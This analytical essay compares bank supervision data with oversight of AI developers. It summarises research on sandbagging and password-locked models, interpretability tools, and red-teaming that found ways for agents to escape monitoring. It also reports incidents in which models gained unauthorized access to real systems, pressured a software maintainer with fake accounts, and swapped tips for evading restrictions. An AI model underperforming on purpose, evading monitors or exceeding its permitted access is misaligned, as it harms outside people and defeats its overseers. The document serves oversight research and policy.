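When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. Gradients seem to have helped because they identify the facts that change the decision. The other tools mostly showed which facts the model had read, and the agent already knew that.

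All these models had planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviours that arose naturally. For example, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The paper tested whether an AI agent could predict the effect of an edit like this from the original conversation.

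The researchers gave the agent three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The agent could only read the model's internals, so the result isn't evidence against methods that alter activations and observe the effects.

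The natural language autoencoder is among the newest of these tools. It is trained to describe a model's activations in plain English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An assessor could use it to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports signs of that suspicion in fewer than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

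The descriptions are easy to read but can be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could use them to pick out a true account of an activation. The monitor succeeded in all 320 comparisons between the true account and an account of a different activation. When the other account was fluent and differed only in one to four false claims, the monitor chose the true one 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assessor could therefore learn the general subject of a model's thinking and still get the crucial detail wrong. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) have since reduced the number of false claims, though they found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

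### Searching for hidden abilities

Fine-tuning has a better record. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

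The investigating team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger, a model that deliberately underperforms, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

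The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The same training improved some of the harmless models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

An assessor who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon may not need to know whether it was hiding the ability. In the game, fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities that black-box testing missed. But the game involved only one investigating team, and models that sandbag on their own may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also found that fine-tuning a model or disturbing its activations can expose failures that ordinary prompts miss, though it tested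 only versions of one small model.

The argument for letting auditors fine-tune models has held up best of those made in 2024. The hope that auditors could read a model's aims from its activations has held up much worse. Auditing games have hardly tested the case for access to training data, internal records and interviews, because the games include no company to investigate.

### The case for judging models by their behaviour

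Some researchers think black-box testing should be the foundation of any assessment because AI systems harm people through their outputs. If a chatbot tells someone to take a fatal dose of a drug, an assessor can see that the answer is harmful without knowing how the model produced it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry less risk than deeper access. Regulators could give the same test to every company and compare the results, which is much harder with tools that assessors must adapt to each model.

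Queries are also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues explained individual behaviours by editing prompts and observing how the answers changed, for $1 to $2 per complete investigation. White-box tools are immature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current tools don't clearly help AI agents that audit models. A regulator that trusted a fluent but false description of a model's thinking could clear a dangerous system or block a safe one. On this view, money for oversight should go to more and better queries.

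The experiments mostly support this view for models that behave much the same whether or not anyone is testing them, but it is weakest for models that change their behaviour when tested. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like honest failures, and more questions of the same kind would have produced more such answers. Behavioural tests can also miss problems because assessors choose the wrong tests. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Anthropic built a model that sought high scores at all costs, and its automated alignment tests found no severe problem. A different black-box test, which required no access to the model's activations, showed that the model would readily take part in a simulated cyberattack.

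Even *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access a minimum and leaves open when assessors need more. The results so far suggest that assessors should ask for flexible queries and fine-tuning first, and treat anything they find in the activations as a lead to check against the model's behaviour. That order could change as the tools improve, and the evidence for it comes largely from models in which researchers had planted secrets. A model that had developed a concealed aim by accident would make a better test, but researchers could use it only after someone had found the aim.

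## What access AI regulators and evaluators have obtained

An assessor can run flexible queries on a model or fine-tune it only if the company agrees or a law requires it. By December 2026, the European Union could demand documents and model access from AI companies, and California could require reports on certain risks. But most of the detailed outside assessments published by then relied on access that companies gave voluntarily. Much of that access went to METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

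These arrangements compare with the FR Y-14 as follows:

| Arrangement | Compulsory | Same for every company | Regular schedule | Enough detail for an outsider's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though banks supply some model outputs |
| EU requests for information | Yes | Not necessarily | No | Depends on the questions |
| EU model evaluations | Yes | Unclear | No | Possibly |
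| California and New York laws | Yes, in New York from 2027 | Topics only | Partly | No |
| METR's work at Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes, for some questions |
| UK and US government testing | No | Partly | No | Yes, for the behaviour tested |

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires these companies to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

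Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or logs, and an assessor can't run a model from source code alone. Access to weights and logs therefore depends on how broadly the Commission reads "appropriate technical means".

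The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to the Act (the Digital Omnibus), which would mainly delay separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on the original date. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

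The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright. The copyright requests went particularly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or hadn't published summaries of their training data.

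The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems that summer. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

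Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties generally apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and at least one of the incidents involved an early version of a model still in testing. A bank, by contrast, must report its loans to the Federal Reserve whether or not it ever offers them to anyone else.

The AI Office's requests are more like the special data requests of the 2009 bank stress test than the FR Y-14. They can examine one problem in depth, but the AI Office can't use the answers to track trends unless it asks every company the same questions at regular intervals. The office also has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's substitute loss rates, so if an answer is missing, it has to press the company for more or open a case against it.

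There appears to be no public record of an Article 92 evaluation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office wouldn't have to build all the expertise for evaluations itself, since METR already gives it technical assistance.

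Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, and to give those evaluators enough access, information and time. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

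The code makes outside testing more regular, but the company still picks the evaluator, whereas a bank can't choose which supervisor receives its loan records.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to report their own assessments. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a very capable model trained with fewer would not count.

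California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This summary is the closest thing in the law to a periodic filing, and it is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

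State officials can use these reports to learn what the developer concluded, but not to calculate the risk themselves. This is much like receiving a bank's written explanation of its own stress test without the loan file. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

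New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state is putting its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who examine companies, but the law gives the office nothing close to a bank examiner's routine access to records.

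Several federal AI bills and drafts were still proposals in early December 2026. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A draft that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

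Federal policy on outside evaluators currently relies on a pledge by AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### METR's estimate from Anthropic's internal data

The most detailed public example of voluntary access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing some of the research. Outsiders can't learn this from product launches alone, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

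METR staff worked on their assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The work took about 1,100 hours, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The Federal Reserve estimates that a bank needs nearly that many hours to prepare one monthly FR Y-14 file.

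*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access from Anthropic than it had expected, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to run the unreleased models itself.

METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

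After considering the interviews and other internal evidence, most of the METR team estimated that the rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 for tasks that a company can specify clearly. They said they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but were less certain of that figure.

This was METR's own estimate, but like the Federal Reserve's trading-loss estimates, it depended on numbers the company had calculated. METR could change the assumptions behind the trend and see how much the estimate changed, but it couldn't rerun the test to check a score for an unreleased model.

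The internal data were still much better evidence than staff impressions. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Individual speed also differs from the company's rate of progress, since a researcher who writes code in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

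### What Anthropic withheld from the public

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and disclose whether a finding depended on it. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

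Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports a doubling. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

The public can't see individual FR Y-14 records either, but the Federal Reserve decides what to publish from them, within the limits of the law. Anthropic, by contrast, decided what METR could publish. It may have had good reasons for every deletion, since an account of how to speed up AI research would interest its competitors. But it also had an interest in how the evidence looked, and nobody outside the arrangement can tell which motive was behind the deletions.

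METR's access showed how much a public summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and the company judged that figure more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

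The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it sounded more certain than the private wording. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Reviews that started from the company's report

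METR had less information for some other reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter their conclusions.

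Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal if the risk were higher. Examples left out of the public report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

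If the conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited abilities, it will stop being valid as they improve. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know this.

An earlier review shows why assessors benefit from having their own evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based part of its case on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, much like recording a blank field in a loan file as zero.

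METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised report, which was fairly close to a resubmission, although no regulator had ordered it.

Gathering records for an outsider can expose problems before the outsider reads them. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material to share with METR later found a set of transcripts that the search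 had missed, which contained a fourth case.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by an AI model, which found no other case as serious. METR did not have to detect the omission, because the company found it while preparing the records for outside review.

### How regular and independent the voluntary access is

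METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, at intervals ranging from 16 days to more than five months. It also published tests of OpenAI models in that period, but no comparable series on another company's risk reports. The reviews of Anthropic were frequent but followed no fixed timetable, and they provide little basis for comparing it with other companies.

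The closest thing to a common exercise was an early 2026 pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could cause serious harm there. All four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR said that, apart from cases noted in the published report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

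The pilot covered agents over a single month, from 16 February to 16 March, so METR would have to repeat it with similar access to show whether the companies' controls were improving.

METR has also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. At OpenAI, they found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring and learned that the company wasn't monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a type of training based on trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Voluntary access can therefore change a company's practice when the company is willing to act on the findings.

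In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

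Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, because METR depends on Anthropic's consent, while a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings. The concern about social ties is also reasonable, but METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. Those ties may still have influenced which questions METR asked or how hard it pressed for evidence.

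Even a fully independent evaluator would have trouble comparing AI companies. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that these companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could verify. The FR Y-14 can use one definition of a late payment because lenders have long roughly agreed on what that is, but AI companies have no settled measure of whether a model might undermine human control.

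### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation and can get access that ordinary customers don't have. For example, it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The institute gave the model a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data. It also left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time.

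Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI published its own account on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default. It later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make an attack less likely.

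The institute could count these failures itself because it ran the tests and kept the transcripts. Repeating the tests also mattered, because if the model misbehaves in 9 out of 43 runs on average, an assessor who ran the test only five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to provide it with major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. Using the same tests on several companies' models makes the results easier to compare. But the agreements are voluntary, and the testers learn much less about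 how a company uses its models internally.

The US institute didn't need an agreement to test three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. DeepSeek had published the weights, so the institute downloaded them and ran the models on its own computers.

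## Whether bank-style reporting would work for AI developers

Most leading developers, unlike DeepSeek, keep their weights private, and several writers have looked to bank supervision for a way to make access routine. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), who teach at the Wharton School, argued for this approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The blog post *Experts Everywhere* (2026) attacks their article but quotes its main argument, that banks are too complex to govern by legislation alone and too dynamic for one-time approval. Conti-Brown and Werbach add that banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish.

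In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something closer to the FR Y-14. A law would forbid companies from training models above some computing threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Supervised companies would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could request more information, interview staff and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

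Other proposals borrow from different parts of financial regulation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Shlomit Wagman, writing in Fortune (2026), prefers the international anti-money-laundering system as a model. Either could set common standards without anyone estimating a company's risk from its raw records.

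Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar, doubts that AI evaluators would resemble bank supervisors. In a CNBC story retold in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), Hill points out that bank examiners can halt a line of business, limit a bank's growth or force out its managers. The embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed could only investigate and report. If the company also chose them and could ignore them, Hill thinks they would look like an internal compliance department.

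Hill's objection about enforcement also applies to data quality. Banks have a reason to correct faulty filings because bad data can raise their capital requirement. AI developers would need a similar incentive to correct theirs.

### Matching the parts

Most of these proposals concern supervisors' powers more than loan-level data. Comparing the FR Y-14 with AI records piece by piece gives a better idea of what could carry over:

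| Bank stress test | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loan and loss records | Logs and incident records | Developers have no standard row, and many harms have no price |
| The supervisor's own scenario | The supervisor's own tests on the weights | A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour |
| The bank's projections | The developer's risk report | Developers don't all answer the same question |
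| A high percentile where data are unusable | An adverse assumption where the developer refuses access | There are few other developers to compare with |

For an AI agent, one row might describe one task and list the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, any attempt to get around a restriction, and whether the company's monitoring caught the attempt. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that black-box tests can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous. Ziegler said an assessor judging the whole system may also need its instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs of attempted actions.

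With such records, a supervisor could make a simple estimate of its own:

unnoticed attempts = tasks × attempts per task × share that monitoring misses

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks in a month and its monitors catch eight attempts to evade a restriction. Outside testers plant similar attempts and find that the monitors miss 20% of them. The agents therefore probably made about ten attempts, or one per million tasks, and the monitors missed two of them.

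The supervisor could then write a harsher scenario. If the company gave its agents five times as much work, the rate of attempts tripled and the monitors missed half, there would be 75 unnoticed attempts a month:

50 million × 3 per million × 0.5 = 75

As in the bank stress test, the company supplies the records and the supervisor chooses the conditions. But the Federal Reserve can use past recessions to estimate how much defaults rise with unemployment, while the tripling here is a guess. The calculation also gives only the number of attempts, not how much damage each would do.

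A supervisor with access to the weights as well as the logs could test newly discovered attacks on models already in use, much as the Federal Reserve can apply a new recession scenario to last year's loan records. It would still need to know what tools and safeguards the company had put around each model.

An AI developer's risk report is most like a bank's projections about itself, which don't determine the bank's capital buffer. Outside reviewers of AI companies often have little besides such a report to start from, as in some of METR's work on Anthropic.

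### When a developer refuses access

The Federal Reserve's substitute loss rates give a bank with ordinary loans a reason to supply good data. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure that would work similarly for AI. It adds up the hours that testers have spent attacking a model, after adjusting them for the testers' independence and access:

credited hours = hours × independence weight × access weight

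The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's weights, 0.7 for fine-tuning, 0.4 for an interface with generous limits and 0.2 for ordinary black-box access. For 1,000 hours of work by a fully independent team, a developer would get credit for 700 hours if it had allowed fine-tuning but 200 if it had allowed only black-box queries. A developer with fewer credited hours would face stronger controls, such as tighter network isolation or slower deployment.

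Mehta calls these weights placeholders. They would need testing, since in the auditing games flexible queries often worked better than tools for reading activations. But the principle is sound, because limited access would count against the developer without the supervisor having to prove that the model was dangerous.

Copying the percentile rule more literally would work less well. With more than 30 banks, the 90th percentile is a bad result but not necessarily the worst. With five comparable developers, it is close to the worst reported result. Even that may be too low if the developer refusing access has the most capable model. In that case the developer would gain by refusing, as would a bank whose loss rate is higher than the substitute rate.

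If a developer refuses a test, the supervisor could instead assume that the model has the dangerous ability the test would have measured. This would be harsh on a developer with a genuine security concern, so the supervisor should first offer to run the test on the developer's premises.

### The case for common reporting

AI companies have much the same incentive as banks to report low risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees, but points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf sees this as a reason not to let the industry police itself.

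Companies can also stay silent about incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents taking over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on evading restrictions. A duty to file incident records wouldn't guarantee that a company reported such a case, but it would make leaving it out a violation.

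The German research on banks' default estimates suggests that reported numbers can become less accurate when a penalty depends on them. An AI regulator should therefore expect a risk score that triggers restrictions to be less reliable than a plain count of tasks.

Mehta expects developers to game such scores and borrows a remedy from the international bank capital rules. Under the latest version, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If a bank's models give $60 billion and the formula gives $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta would have AI developers disclose their own score alongside one from a standard table, so anyone could see the difference.

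Common reporting would also make companies easier to compare. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and a governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* called it "meager". A reader can't tell whether a short report reflects a safe model, limited testing or a decision to say little. Fixed fields and a fixed date would remove some of that doubt. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argued that regulators could already specify categories of information for developers to report.

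A supervisor that received the same records from every developer could notice patterns that no single company sees. Mehta gives the example of a way to defeat safeguards that works at two companies in the same reporting period, where each company might treat it as a fault in its own system. The Federal Reserve wants to identify the financial sponsors behind corporate borrowers for a similar reason, though it can find connections between borrowers within a single bank's loans.

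### What outsiders got wrong about computing power

Outsiders without company data can make large mistakes even about basic facts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

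Misjudging how much computing power a company used to train a model distorts estimates of how AI is improving. Suppose a new model performs as well as one trained by the old methods with 12 times the computing power of its predecessor. If outsiders think the company used four times as much computing power as before, they will attribute a threefold gain to better methods. If it really used only twice as much, the gain from better methods was sixfold. A government that believed the first estimate would overestimate how much it could slow progress by restricting chips.

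California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so an outsider who overestimated a model's training compute could wrongly conclude that the law covered it. A supervisor with a record of each training run could see which models fell below the threshold, and could argue for a better one if some of those models were among the most capable.

The FR Y-14 would probably be easiest to copy for reporting training runs. Computing power can be measured, and the supervisor could compare the declared runs with data centre records, much as the Federal Reserve compares loan files with a bank's public accounts. A company could still hide a run by using computers it hadn't declared.

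### Rare disasters and no common unit

The Federal Reserve can estimate default rates because borrowers default often. AI developers have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one, and even lesser incidents may be too rare for a precise estimate. Anthropic found four cases of its models gaining unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Even if it found every case, that count is consistent with an average of anywhere between about one and ten in a similar amount of testing.

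Developers could report near misses too, such as attempts that a monitor blocked. These would be far more common than disasters, so supervisors could see whether the rate was rising. But it would be hard to know how many near misses correspond to a disaster. This problem is milder for banks' new covenant data, because some loans will eventually default and supervisors can then see how much warning a broken covenant gave.

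The bank stress test handles rare events poorly, such as the largest operational losses, and AI catastrophes would be even harder to assess. Ziegler warns that a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never try, so a long record of harmless tasks would not rule it out.

AI harms also have no common unit like the dollar. The Federal Reserve can add a mortgage loss to a trading loss and subtract both from capital, but there is no agreed way to add the harm from a cyberattack to the harm from assistance with a biological weapon. Mehta's proposed measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do multiplies the model's effective training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. If one evaluator scores a model's autonomy at 0.4 and another scores it at 0.8, the second estimate will be twice the first, and no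 one will be able to tell from later losses which was right.

Mehta acknowledges that such numbers could import "the appearance of rigour" from banking and provide false assurance. The proposal treats them as measurements to test in a pilot. That is a reasonable argument for collecting the data, but a weak one for basing automatic penalties on them yet.

A more favourable comparison in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI shares the problems that led to self-regulation in finance, including rapid innovation and companies that know more than their regulators. Wills similarly considers uncertainty a reason for supervision, because supervisors can learn and adjust before the government sets detailed rules. On this view, the early filings would mainly help supervisors learn what to ask. The 2009 bank stress test worked partly this way, since regulators had to request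 much of the data as they went, but they already knew what counted as a loss.

### Theft and privacy

Theft of a model's weights would be worse than theft of a loan file, because the thief could run the model and remove its safeguards. *Experts Everywhere* objects that the US government has a poor record of countering Chinese espionage and that its employees leak confidential data. Wills also accepts that supervisors' access could make them a target.

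The regulator doesn't have to hold a model's weights. Mehta's reporting scheme would exclude weights and user data, and inspectors could test a model in a secure room or through a controlled interface. If only the developer holds the weights, there is one fewer place to steal them from, but the regulator depends on the company to provide the right model and enough computing power to test it.

Chatbot logs are harder to handle than loan records because they contain more private information. A mortgage record includes a credit score and a ZIP code, while a conversation with a chatbot may include details of a user's illness or marriage, or unpublished code. Even under the confidentiality rules that protect FR Y-14 data, sending a regulator every conversation would be unwise.

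A supervisor could start with AI agents working inside the company, the systems Mehta's proposal covers, because their logs would contain much less from the public. For other uses, the developer could file counts and let inspectors search the underlying records on the developer's computers. Searching the records would avoid the weakness that counts alone would share with segment data.

The developer could still alter records before an inspector saw them. To make such changes detectable, it could file a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone edited them. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the conversations. It would let inspectors detect later edits, but not events that the developer had never logged.

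Users and companies may also fear the supervisor. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, demand backdoors into their systems or punish companies that are out of political favour. The paper proposes legal limits on how officials use the data, a board with members from industry and civil society, and a rule that the scheme expires unless the legislature renews it. Bank supervisors could abuse similar powers, but these limits matter more for AI because many AI systems handle users' private thoughts.

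### Staff and speed

Supervisors would have to compete with AI companies for staff. A plan attributed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would reportedly have the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise a self-regulatory body for AI. According to another Lawfare article, the SEC has unmatched experience with such bodies but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for dangerous abilities.

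Bank examinations can take teams of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). Twelve people working full-time for twelve weeks would spend 5,760 hours, more than five times what METR spent estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

There are fewer leading AI developers than large banks, and Conti-Brown and Werbach suggest funding supervision with industry fees. Wills thinks the chance to make important decisions would attract some experts despite lower pay. Standard filings would let staff write one analysis and run it on every company's records.

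Fees and filing costs could also protect the largest companies from competition. Hill notes that continuous supervision is expensive for banks and favours those large enough to afford it. A materiality threshold would help, as it does for the FR Y-14. The leading developers should be able to afford reporting if it costs about as much as the official average of $1.6 million a year per bank, but that figure covers banks that have already built their reporting systems.

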